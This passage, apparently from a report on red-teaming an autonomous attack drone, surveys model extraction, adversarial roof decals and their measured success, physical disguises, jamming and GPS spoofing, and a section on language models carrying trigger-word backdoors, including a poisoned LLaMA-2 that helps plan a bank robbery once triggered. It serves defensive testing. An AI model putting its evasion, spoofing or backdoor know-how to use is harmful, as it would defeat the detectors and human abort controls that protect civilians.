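Once the drone is in service, an enemy can try to extract its model by reading the weights from a captured drone, or by sending the detector many inputs and training an imitation on the outputs. The second method works best against an online service that returns a label and a score for every picture. A drone in flight reveals little more than whether it attacked, so capture or a network intrusion seems the greater danger for this weapon. The techniques DARPA wants SABER to explore include extracting a model's weights by cyber means to improve later attacks.

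A red team can simulate capture by giving specialists a drone and a deadline, or simulate imitation by allowing them a limited number of queries to the model. A common measure of the resulting copy, g, is how often it agrees with the original, f, written P( g(x) = f(x) ). Agreement on ordinary pictures can be misleading, though, because the enemy mainly wants a copy to practise attacks on. The red team should therefore design attacks on the copy and count how many also defeat the original.

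How much an attack benefits from access to the exact model varies a good deal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals to hide vehicles from AI models looking down from above. They tested the decals on simulated aerial images, counting only vehicles that a model had found without the decal. Most of the models were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing a box. Decals designed with full access to one of these, SegFormer-B0, defeated it 14.7 per cent of the time on average. Against models they were not designed for, the same decals succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0, and 77.5 per cent of the time on DeepLabv3. The DeepLabv3 figure should be treated with caution, because Shrestha and colleagues report that an anomalous share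 of vehicles qualified for that test.

The researchers also compared two models, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, that differed mainly in one component. Against ConvNeXt-T, a decal designed for that model gained 15.2 percentage points over an ordinary decal, while one designed for Swin-T gained 6.0. Against Swin-T, the decal designed for it gained 5.6 points and the one designed for ConvNeXt-T gained 3.2. Designing the decal for the model it was used against roughly doubled the gain, although each figure comes from a single run. A failed attempt to extract the model is therefore only limited reassurance, since an enemy may still do some damage by practising on a public model.

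### Use

Evasion happens after all this work is finished, when the enemy changes what the drone's camera sees. In its simplest form, the attacker looks for the smallest permitted change to an image that produces a wrong output:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

The image x is a grid of numbers, and δ is the change the attacker adds to them. ‖δ‖ measures the size of that change, for example as the largest change to any one pixel. The altered image must still be a valid picture, and f(x + δ) ≠ y means the detector no longer gives the correct answer y.

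With white-box access, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how the detector's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the detector towards a wrong answer, then recalculates the gradient and repeats until the answer is wrong. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a much simplified detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.1. A vehicle that scored 0.55 would then score 0.45, below a threshold of 0.50, and a person might not see the change.

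Testers can report the smallest successful change, or limit the size of the change and report how often the attack works. Both figures depend on how well the testers search for attacks. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked Swin-T, their search failed to converge. Their decal succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, about as often as an ordinary decal, which could have led someone to conclude that the model was almost immune. After they repaired the search, the success rate on the same model rose to 5.9 per cent.

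### From pixels to painted roofs

An enemy on the ground can't edit pixels inside the drone's camera. He has to put something in the scene, and it must work although he doesn't control the drone's angle, distance, light or weather. The optimisation then becomes

minimise E_θ[ S( x(δ, θ) ) ] over printable patterns δ

Here x(δ, θ) is the picture of a vehicle carrying pattern δ under viewing conditions θ, S is the detector's confidence that a vehicle is there, and E_θ is the average over possible conditions. The attacker now looks for one object that works well across thousands of pictures, instead of the smallest change to one picture.

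Road signs provided an early example. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) printed changes for signs and tried them from different distances and angles, as Shrestha and colleagues recount. A driver's view of a nearby sign is much sharper than a drone's view of a car roof, though. From above, the number of pattern elements that fall across one image pixel is

ρ = Rg / s

where R is the number of elements across the pattern, s is its width in metres and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In the simulated images, a pattern 2 metres wide had 256 elements, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres. About seven elements therefore fell across each pixel, and the camera averaged the finest detail away. As the drone climbs, g grows and more of the pattern disappears.

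In the simulations, a decal seen from almost directly above defeated SegFormer-B0 69.1 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked from more than 60 degrees off vertical. A decal that might seem harmless in a test at cruising height could therefore become effective as a drone dives on its target, after the drone has committed to the attack.

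Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much an attacker loses by having to use one printed design for every vehicle. They compared four kinds of decal on the same 24 overhead images:

| Decal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Designed for one image, any colours | 100% |
| Designed for one image, printable colours | 100% |
| One design for every vehicle, any colours | 58.3% |
| One design for every vehicle, printable colours | 41.7% |

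Across the full test set, which included higher and more slanted views, the success rate of the printable design for every vehicle dropped to 12.7 per cent. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, so just covering part of the roof accounted for much of the effect.

For the example drone, the results on detectors matter more. None of the four detectors in the study lost more than 2.6 percentage points beyond the effect of an ordinary decal. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success would have come from any object of that size on the roof. A red team that reports a success rate without this comparison may lead developers to spend months defending against a pattern when the real weakness is partial cover.

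### What happened outside the simulator

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector never lost the vehicle. If the decal's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − p)²¹, which equals 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent. The test therefore could not rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation had predicted.

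It may be weaker still, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose mostly repeat one another, there are effectively seven trials, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 35 per cent. According to the paper, the bound applies to the die-cast models, and nobody should cite it for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Tests with real cars look more favourable to the attacker. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, an older detector, with roof patches and with strips laid around the car. In digital images, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent and the roof patch cut it by 72.6 per cent.

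In physical tests on a side street, with a camera about 40 metres up, the order reversed and roof patches worked better than strips. Patches cut average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while strips cut it to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, whereas small placement errors or changes of angle can make the strips less effective. Their table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new.

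This conflicts less with the weak results from the die-cast models than it seems to. Woo and Lee measured how far the confidence score fell, while Shrestha and colleagues counted the vehicles the detector lost. If the example drone needs a score of 0.50, a large fall from 0.90 to 0.60 still leaves the score high enough. In the field, Woo and Lee also compared a car carrying a patch with a bare one, so their measure can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof. In their digital test, even a random roof patch reduced mean average precision, a standard summary of detection quality, from 56 to 20 per cent.

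The choice of measure also affects their conclusion about weather. They found that patches optimised with simulated rain, fog and snow reduced confidence less than patches optimised without them, and concluded that such training doesn't necessarily help the attacker. But the weather-trained patches lowered mean average precision more in every comparison, so a red team that reported only confidence could pick the weaker patch.

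Woo and Lee also do not show that objects beside a target always work badly in the field. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, cites another method that places its pattern outside the box a detector draws around an object and reportedly succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time in real-world tests. Testers therefore need to look for attacks that use the vehicle's surroundings as well as the vehicle itself.

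Adding a heat-sensing camera makes the attacker's task harder, because ink that changes a roof's colour may hardly affect how it looks in infrared. But a second sensor doesn't guarantee safety. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes an attack on both kinds of camera that exploits emissivity, the degree to which a material gives off heat radiation. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that uses misalignment between the two images against detectors that combine them. Trackers need their own tests, since a vehicle that disappears for one frame may reappear in the next. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) covers tracking and infrared evasion as well as detection.

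On the example drone, testers should vary the visible pattern, the surface temperature and the alignment of the cameras, then check whether the tracker loses the vehicle long enough to prevent an attack. Testing each camera alone would not show what happens when the cameras disagree.

### Disguises that no gradient suggests

A gradient search tests only the changes that a researcher allows. For example, a search limited to recolouring a square metre of a vehicle's roof will not test the effect of parking the vehicle under a tree.

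In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a DARPA test of a person detector. Engineers spent several days training the detector on Marines who walked around it, then challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded without needing the model's weights or a printed pattern. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

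The story is an anecdote, not a controlled trial, and the detector was a prototype trained on a few days of data. But it probably failed because it had learned to recognize people by how they look when walking, and the Marines no longer looked that way. Other detectors can fail for the same reason.

For the example drone, a red team should therefore include soldiers as well as machine-learning specialists. The soldiers might try to fool the detector with branches, tarpaulins, mud, smoke or a hay cart. The team can record how many disguises they try, how long each takes to prepare and how often it works. When a disguise works, the specialists can vary it systematically to find out why. The results can be misleading if the soldiers know too much about the detector, or if they get only an afternoon when an enemy would have months.

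### Do laboratory results set an upper limit?

DARPA treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound on what these attacks can do, because a battlefield enemy may not have a researcher's control over the inputs or access to the weights. An enemy's attack must also work despite changing light, moving cameras and the sensor's own image processing. DARPA considers it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

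The decal experiments support this for printed patterns. The success rate was 100 per cent when the researchers designed each decal for a single image, but it fell as they required one design to work on every vehicle and from greater heights. Using the 100 per cent figure to predict battlefield results would badly overestimate the threat.

But the argument depends on a condition. If A_lab(x) contains every change that the laboratory attacker may make, and A_field(x) every change open to the enemy, then

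if A_field(x) ⊆ A_lab(x), then R_field ≤ R_lab

where R_field and R_lab are the error rates under the worst attack in each set. The Marines broke this condition, because a cardboard box is not a small change to the pixels of a walking person. A detector could resist every tiny pixel change in the laboratory and still miss the box.

The bound also requires the laboratory team to find the worst attack in its own set. The failed search on Swin-T produced a success rate less than a tenth of the repaired search's, which would have been useless as an upper limit. The model tested in the laboratory must also be the same as the one used in the field, but compression can make them differ.

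Access is less of an obstacle for an intelligence service with a captured drone than for a front-line unit. If the service also breaks into the data pipeline, it can edit training pictures pixel by pixel, a degree of control that DARPA says an attacker in the field will lack. The upper-bound argument is therefore strongest for visual evasion by a poorly informed enemy and much weaker for poisoning and backdoors.

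An attack that works in the laboratory is worth testing in the field, but developers should still do field testing when an attack fails in the laboratory, especially since the attack that worked best on Woo and Lee's digital images was not the one that worked best on the street.

### Language models that give orders

If a later version of the example drone took its flight plans from a language model, an attacker could also plant a backdoor in that model, triggered by a particular phrase. Because the model would output plans, testers would need to do more than count wrong labels. They would have to check whether each plan stayed inside the permitted area, used only approved targets and kept every required human approval.

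Public test programmes provide little help with this. SABER and the Pentagon's testing manual both concentrate on models that interpret sensor data and leave out generative ones. TrojAI studied backdoors in language models, but Reese and colleagues say it did not cover agents (models that take actions), advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

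Their experiments still show what testers might look for. One used a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 that had been poisoned by reversing some of the human preferences used to train it. The model refused to help a user rob a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the same request ended with a nonsense trigger word. A flight-planning model with such a backdoor could pass every exercise in which nobody used the trigger word.

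In another experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise backdoor behaviour from a language model's internal activity. On the same scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any point after it. Hidden behaviour can therefore leave a trace inside the model, but the researchers already knew the triggers, so the result doesn't show that a tester could find an unknown backdoor.

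For the later drone, a red team could plant known triggers in copies of the planning model and run those copies through simulated missions. Some triggers should build up over several messages. The team should count the unsafe plans that reach a drone as well as the unsafe sentences the model writes, because the decision software may reject a bad plan before it does any harm, but the plan may be fatal if every drone accepts it.

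## Testing the communications

Even a perfect detector would not help the example drone if an enemy could jam its orders, forge them or replace its software. Testers therefore check the communication stack for availability (messages arrive in time to be useful), authenticity (they come from the sender they name), integrity (nobody has altered them on the way) and confidentiality (outsiders can't read them). A link can have some of these properties without the others. For example, encryption keeps an order secret but doesn't stop an enemy from jamming it.

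| Layer | Main property | Simulated attack | Place of test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal | Availability | Jamming | Shielded chamber, then open range | Orders arrive late or not at all |
| Link and mesh network | Availability, authenticity | Disabled or false relays, floods of traffic | Simulator, then several drones on a range | The network splits or admits a stranger |
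| Command messages | Authenticity, integrity | Forged, altered, repeated or delayed orders | Bench | The drone obeys an order it should reject |
| Control station | Confidentiality, integrity | Break-in by an outsider, misuse by an insider | Closed copy of the network | An intruder reads or changes mission data unnoticed |
| Satellite navigation input | Availability, authenticity | Jamming and spoofing | Simulator or shielded chamber | The drone treats a false position as reliable |
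| Software-update channel | Authenticity, integrity | Tampered or outdated update | Bench and supplier's build system | The drone installs it |

In a bench test, engineers connect the drone's radio and computer by cable in an ordinary laboratory. A shielded chamber has walls that stop radio waves, so testers can transmit inside it without interfering with radios outside.

### Radio signal and network

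A jammer's effect depends on how much of its power reaches the receiver. With similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the station's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. In the chamber, testers raise the jamming in steps and record the ratio at which orders stop arriving. Suppose the radio copes until the jamming is ten times stronger than the signal, and the station is 10 kilometres away. A jammer with the same power as the station would have to come within about 3 kilometres of the drone, while one with 100 times the power could succeed from about 32. Hills, antenna direction and the drone's own body change these distances, so testers still need to check them in flight.

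Each direction of the link between operator and drone needs its own test, because a jammer can block the orders going up to the drone without blocking the pictures coming back. The operator may then see a bus drive into the target area, but her abort order won't reach the drone. Her screen should warn her when the drone stops acknowledging her messages.

Average availability can hide the failures that matter most. A link that works for 99 per cent of a 30-minute flight is down for 18 seconds, and if those seconds coincide with the weapon's dive, the operator can't stop the attack. A useful pass mark would be a maximum time for an abort order to arrive while the red team jams the link at the worst possible moment.

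Drones that relay each other's messages form a mesh network. If each hop delivers a message 90 per cent of the time, a route with three hops delivers it 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). With two independent routes of this kind, at least one delivers the message about 93 per cent of the time. But routes are not independent if they share a relay or pass near the same jammer. The red team should therefore disable the best-connected drone, rather than a random one, and measure how long the others take to find new routes. It should also try to rejoin the network with a "captured" drone after the unit has cancelled that drone's keys.

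*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), requires testers to measure performance when links are disrupted, disconnected, intermittent or short of bandwidth. Testers should also treat the radio's antennas and waveforms as possible entry points for an attacker, as well as targets for jamming.

### Orders and the station that sends them

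On the bench, a red team can send the drone thousands of forged and damaged orders and see whether it accepts any. The team can also record a genuine order and resend it later. The order's authentication code will still be valid, so the drone needs a counter or a time stamp to recognise that the order is old.

A genuine order can cause harm if it arrives late. Suppose the tracker labels a tank "vehicle 7" and the operator approves an attack on it. Interference delays her order for 20 seconds, during which the tracker loses the tank and reassigns its number to a bus. The drone then receives her unaltered order to attack vehicle 7, which is now the bus. Testers should therefore delay real orders as well as sending false ones. An approval should expire quickly and identify its target by more than a number that the tracker can reuse.

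Once an order has passed through the radio, it travels along the drone's internal wiring, which may not use internet protocols. The Department of War lists the embedded devices on such wiring among the things to test, and wants testers to examine whether they authenticate and validate incoming data. Without these checks, someone who tampered with the camera might use it to send a false order to the warhead's controller.

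At the control station, the red team tries to read mission data, move the boundary on the map or put a false picture on the operator's screen. Testers should record when the team gets in, when it first causes harm and when the defenders stop it. If the team gets in at 10:00, moves the boundary at 10:40 and is still inside when the alarm sounds at 11:00, the defence has failed because the alarm detected the intrusion 20 minutes after the boundary moved.

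### Satellite navigation

Jamming a satellite receiver usually leaves an obvious gap, and the drone can fall back on its motion sensors and camera. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still produces a position. The dangerous case is when

|p̂(t) − p(t)| > m and the drone treats p̂(t) as reliable

Here p(t) is the drone's true position at time t, p̂(t) is its own estimate and m is the largest error the mission allows. Simple software can reject an estimate that jumps by a kilometre in a second. A false drift of half a metre per second resembles wind or sensor error, but in five minutes it moves the estimate by 150 metres, which could put a village on the wrong side of the boundary. Testers should try a range of drifts and record how large the error becomes before the drone raises an alarm.

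Engineers can feed false signals to the receiver through a cable, which radiates almost nothing. But this bypasses the antenna, and some antennas resist spoofing by suppressing signals from the wrong direction. To test an antenna like that, engineers need a chamber with transmitters at several angles.

### Software updates

The signature test for model files also applies to the drone's radio software and maps. The red team should also try to install software on the drone that the developer signed a year ago. The signature is genuine, but the software may contain a flaw that engineers have since fixed.

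An attacker who reaches the supplier's build system can insert code into software before anyone signs it. The Department of War therefore includes "software factories", the people and tools that produce and distribute code, among the targets for testing. Testers may not get permission to attack a working factory, so an umpire sometimes uses a "white card" to give the team assumed control of, for instance, a build server. The team then shows what an enemy could do from there, but the exercise doesn't test how hard it would be to take over the server.

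### The Pentagon's six phases

For years, the Pentagon organised this work into six phases. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) describes them in detail. Applied to the example drone, they would run as follows:

1. **Understand the requirements.** Testers turn a vague demand for a "secure link" into something measurable, such as rejecting every order without a valid code.
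2. **Characterise the attack surface.** They list the ways in, including the radio, the station and the technician's laptop, and plan how to test them.
3. **Cooperative vulnerability identification.** Testers look for faults with the developer's help, and engineers repair them as development continues.
4. **Adversarial developmental testing.** A team playing the enemy attacks the drone's critical functions and checks whether it can recover in time to finish its mission.
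5. **Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment.** Operational testers openly examine a drone that matches the production version, in realistic surroundings and with its real users.
6. **Adversarial assessment.** A red team attacks a trained unit equipped with the drone. Testers record the effects on the mission and how well the unit and its network defenders respond.

Testers return to the first two phases whenever the design or the threat changes significantly. Phases 3 and 4 belong to developmental testing, and 5 and 6 to operational testing.

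Cooperative tests come before adversarial ones partly because they find more faults for the same effort. A red team that starts too early may get in through a factory-set password within minutes. It will learn a lot about what that password allows, but perhaps nothing about 30 other faults in the system. Testers with design documents and user accounts can search the whole system, and engineers can then remove the easy ways in before the red team arrives.

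Phase 5 also serves as reconnaissance for phase 6, giving the red team information that a real enemy might spend years collecting. The time the red team takes to break in is therefore a poor guide to how long a front-line enemy would need. The Department of Defense advises testers to leave enough time between the two phases for repairs, but not so much that the findings become outdated.

Adversarial testing also requires scarcer people. Red teams that work on the Pentagon's live networks need certification from the National Security Agency and accreditation from US Cyber Command. They also need rules of engagement and an observer who can halt the test. If engineers can't quickly restore a damaged network, those rules will be tighter and the test less thorough. The programme should therefore build a copy of the network that the team can break.

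### What replaced the phases

The six phases are no longer the official scheme for developmental testing. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) announced that new policy would retire them and much of their vocabulary. By July 2025, the Pentagon had a third version of the guidebook, which *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) presented as new. The manual took effect on 25 February 2026. It describes a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, and lists 26 types of test to choose from.

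The cycle suits a drone whose software changes every month, because testers don't have to fit each update into a sequence designed for a single development programme. They can also combine cooperative and adversarial work in one event, which is known as purple teaming. Helping the defenders could make the attack less of a surprise, so the Department of War requires planners to keep the two activities from interfering with each other.

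The new manual forbids testers to skip a component because they know it will fail. This rule matters when a programme is late, since its managers might prefer to leave a known fault out of the report. The manual also covers technology still in research and systems that carry no weapons, so the unarmed relay drone needs its own cyber testing even though Directive 3000.09 leaves it out.

The old order still makes sense, though it is no longer compulsory. A programme with one week of red-team time will learn more from that week if engineers have already fixed the obvious vulnerabilities.

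### When the link is lost

Before the drone can follow its lost-link behaviour, it has to detect that the link is lost. Suppose the station sends a short signal every second, and ordinary interference blocks 10 per cent of these signals at random. If the drone declares the link lost after three misses in a row, it will raise about 1.6 false alarms in a 30-minute flight. If it waits for six, a false alarm will happen about once in 600 flights, but at 30 metres per second the drone will travel 180 metres while it waits. If the link fails during a final dive lasting five seconds, the drone will hit the target before it detects the loss.

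Testers should therefore cut the link at five moments: during the search, while the operator considers a target, after she approves it, during the dive, and on the way home. At each moment, they can try a complete loss, a loss in one direction, an intermittent loss, and a loss that coincides with satellite jamming. Each of the resulting 20 cases needs several runs. Engineers can start on the bench, then fly selected cases over an empty range with an inert warhead. The drone should carry a separate safety radio so that range staff can end the flight if the drone heads the wrong way.

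Testers can easily create a clean break by switching off the station's transmitter. But jamming can let through enough short signals to keep the drone from registering the link as lost, while blocking the longer messages that carry orders. A drone that passes the switch-off test may therefore fail under real jamming. Testers should also check what happens when the link returns. An approval that has been waiting in the station's computer for five minutes should not trigger an attack.

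To compare the possible behaviours, suppose the enemy jams 40 of every 100 flights and the operator needs to call off an attack in five of every 100.

If the drone returns when jammed, the unit loses 40 missions but no drones, as long as the drone can still navigate. An enemy who also jams satellite signals may prevent it from getting home, and one who follows it may find the soldiers who launched it. Testers should check how accurately the drone returns without satellite signals and whether its route is predictable.

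If the drone **loiters**, the effect on the mission depends on how long the jamming lasts. A drone with a 40-minute battery and a 10-minute flight each way can spend 20 minutes over the area. A short burst of jamming wastes some of that time, and 20 minutes of jamming ends the mission. While it circles, the drone is also within reach of enemy guns. It has to switch to another behaviour before the battery runs too low, so testers should let the battery run down to see whether it switches in time.

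If each drone **aborts**, breaking off any attack and coming down in a place chosen before launch, the unit loses 40 missions and perhaps 40 drones. An enemy who recovers a drone intact can study its model and keys. Aborting may still be the best choice when a drone is diving towards a street, as long as it can steer away and the chosen place is really empty.

If the drone **continues** when its link is jammed, the unit loses no missions to jamming, but nobody can stop a mistake. If 40% of flights are jammed and five in every 100 need to be aborted, and the two are unrelated, they will coincide in two of every 100 flights (0.40 × 5). An enemy who wants the drone to hit civilians would jam the link when they appear, which could raise the figure to five. The enemy might also create the need to abort by driving a vehicle of the listed type into a crowd and then jamming the link.

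Directive 3000.09 limits this choice for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If they lose contact, they must not select and engage targets that an operator has not already selected. In supervised mode, the example drone could therefore finish an approved attack but not begin a new one. In autonomous mode, it may continue within the time and area limits set by its commander, so it needs reliable position data.

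The programme can choose a different response to lost contact for each phase of the flight. If the drone loses contact during the search, it could loiter for two minutes and then return, but in the dive it could abort. Each rule adds cases to test, particularly around the switch from one rule to another.

The war in Ukraine shows why designers are tempted to let drones continue after the link fails. Jamming there has been so heavy that both sides have used software that can keep a drone on its target without a link. They have also used drones guided through long optical fibres, which carry orders and pictures without radio. But a fibre can snag or snap, so these drones still need a lost-link test.

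Testers should measure failure rates themselves rather than infer them from wartime losses. A unit often can't tell whether a missing drone was lost to jamming, gunfire or a faulty battery. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate, and both keep changing their equipment. Testers can still use reports from the front to choose realistic jammers.

### Why jamming tests are hard to hold outdoors

Radio interference from a test can spread beyond the range and disrupt satellite signals used by aircraft, telephone networks and emergency services. A jammer that is 100 times stronger than a satellite signal at 1 kilometre equals it at 10 kilometres if nothing stands in the way. Jamming is generally illegal in the United States, and military testers have to coordinate with the authorities that manage airspace and radio spectrum. Spoofing can be worse for bystanders because a pilot is less likely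 to notice a false position than a lost signal.

Security is another obstacle to live jamming tests, because a foreign listener near the range could learn which jamming defeats the drone. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a survey of what American test ranges lack, lists safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing.

Even where testers are allowed to jam signals, they may not have the right equipment. DOT&E wants more jammers, of more kinds, to imitate those a major power would use against satellite navigation and data links. It also asks for mobile recorders to capture every signal present in a test. Without a recording, testers may be unable to tell whether the drone lost its link because of the jammer, a passing radar or its own radio.

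Simulation avoids these problems, but it includes only what engineers thought to model. It may give a drone a perfect antenna, even though a real drone's wing blocks part of the signal when the drone turns. It may also leave out signals reflecting off buildings, other units crowding the same frequencies, and operators getting tired. The simulated enemy may be out of date too. DOT&E reports that major rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of those weapons. For recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes, testers had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

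Testers can partly get around the restrictions when they jam the drone's data link. The effect of jamming depends mostly on the ratio of jamming power to signal power, so testers can reduce the power of the station and the jammer by the same factor and disturb a smaller area. This stops working when the signals become so weak that the receiver's own noise matters. It also doesn't work for satellite navigation, because testers can't reduce the power of the satellites.

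A sensible programme would run hundreds of cases in simulation, repeat the most important ones in a chamber and fly a few outdoors. If the simulator predicts that the drone will miss 10 per cent of its orders but the drone misses 30 per cent in flight, engineers need to correct the simulator before relying on its other predictions.

### How easily testers have broken in

The best-known public evidence on real weapons is old. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the congressional auditor GAO, reviewed tests of major weapons under development. Testers playing the enemy took control of systems relatively easily and mostly went unnoticed. Between 2012 and 2017, they routinely found, in nearly all weapons under development, faults that could endanger the mission. According to OODA Loop (2018), one two-person team gained access to a weapon within an hour and full control within a day. Some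 owners and developers did not realise that testers had broken into their systems.

These figures are hard to apply to another weapon without knowing how much access the testers had. One weapon in the audit kept out remote users but not insiders, Lygaas reported for the news site CyberScoop. The auditors thought the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the faults, because the tests were limited.

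More recent results are still poor. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six of 12 military systems as survivable, four as not survivable and two as partly survivable. Weakness against cyber attack was the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, were survivable. The rise to 50 per cent may not mean much, because if the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. The office also evaluates different systems each year, and survivability covers more than communications.

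Limits on testing may have left further problems undetected. In the same year, DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. The limitations it found included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test.

Jamming gets less attention than intrusion. DOT&E reports that cyber attack remains the most common non-kinetic threat in its tests, ahead of threats in the electromagnetic spectrum. A programme could therefore have several cyber reports on the example drone but little evidence of how its radio performs against a modern jammer.

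The office is now less able to fill this gap itself. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that staff cuts left the office short of expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. Congressional auditors found that it removed 90 programmes from a list of 173 after an order from Hegseth. The auditors date the list of 173 to May 2025, but the office gives the same total for the end of September, so it is unclear when the programmes were removed. Some had ended or merged, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

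### The Army's command network

An autonomous weapon may depend on a network that somebody else built. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a command network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. A drone could receive its targets through a similar network. Anduril and its partners, including Palantir and Microsoft, built the NGC2 prototype under a $100 million contract. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

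On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, told officials in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the memo. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 high-severity faults in its code, and three others each had more than 200 faults that needed assessment. According to ExecutiveGov, Chiulli also criticised an apparent rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

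Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which could be true even if the network around it was insecure. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing security problems.

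Both sides have a point. Early testing is supposed to find faults, and a prototype with many known faults may be in better shape than one that nobody has examined. The memo's verdict rested on missing controls and faulty code, and the published accounts do not describe a red team breaking in. But access limits and activity logs are basic protections that developers should build in from the start. Without logs, the Army might not have known whether anyone had already misused the system.

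The case also shows that a system can do well in a demonstration and still be insecure. At the end of September, Anduril publicised an exercise in which soldiers used the system to fire 26 live artillery missions, sending digital orders in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. The exercise is evidence of the system's speed when no enemy is on the network, but an intruder with the same access might have been able to read those orders just as quickly.

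The Army has since expanded the project. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer, under a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion that it had awarded in March. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials described tighter checks, with every application now going through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational network. Security teams keep scanning each application in use. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences alongside its trials and passed its findings to the developers.

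Scans should catch many of the coding faults that Chiulli listed. They are much less likely to reveal whether a soldier with a low clearance can still open a restricted target list. A tester has to check that by logging in as that soldier and trying to open the list.

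## Testing models and communications together

Engineers usually attack the example drone's detector and jam its radio in separate tests, but an enemy can do both on the same flight. The combined harm may be far greater than the separate tests suggest, because the main protection against the detector's mistakes is an operator who can call off an attack by radio.

### A supervisor and a jammed radio

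In a hypothetical example, a weapon selects its own targets while a supervisor watches and can stop any attack. Its model picks a wrong target in 5 per cent of engagements. The supervisor stops 90 per cent of these attacks, so 0.5 per cent of engagements end in a strike on a wrong target.

If an enemy jams the link and the weapon continues without it, the supervisor can't stop any of the model's ordinary errors, which occur in 5 per cent of engagements. If the enemy doesn't jam the link but disguises vehicles so well that the model errs 40 per cent of the time, the supervisor still stops nine errors in ten, so errors get through in 4 per cent of engagements. If the enemy does both, errors get through in 40 per cent of engagements.

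| What the enemy does | Wrong strikes if the weapon continues without its link | Wrong strikes if it aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Jams the link | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks the model | 4% | 4% |
| Does both | 40% | 0% |

A programme that ran only separate tests might estimate the combined effect by adding the individual effects. For the weapon that continues, jamming adds 4.5 percentage points to the normal rate and the attack on the model adds 3.5. The programme would therefore predict a rate of 8.5 per cent for both together, when the true rate is almost five times as high.

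Multiplying the effects of the two attacks gives the right combined rate only if the supervisor catches errors caused by the attack on the model as often as ordinary ones. She does here. Jamming makes wrong strikes 10 times as common and the attack on the model makes them 8 times as common, so the rate rises from 0.5 per cent to 0.5 × 10 × 8 = 40 per cent. Suppose instead that the enemy's patterned panels look so odd on her screen that she stops 99 per cent of the errors they cause. With the link working, only 0.4 per cent of engagements then go wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.5 per cent with no attack. Multiplying now gives 4 per cent for the combined attack, but the true figure is still 40 per cent, because she can't stop the errors she sees when the link is jammed. If the panels fool her too, and she stops only half of the errors with the link working, multiplying gives an impossible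 200 per cent.

The example follows from a simple formula:

U = e × (1 − s × a)

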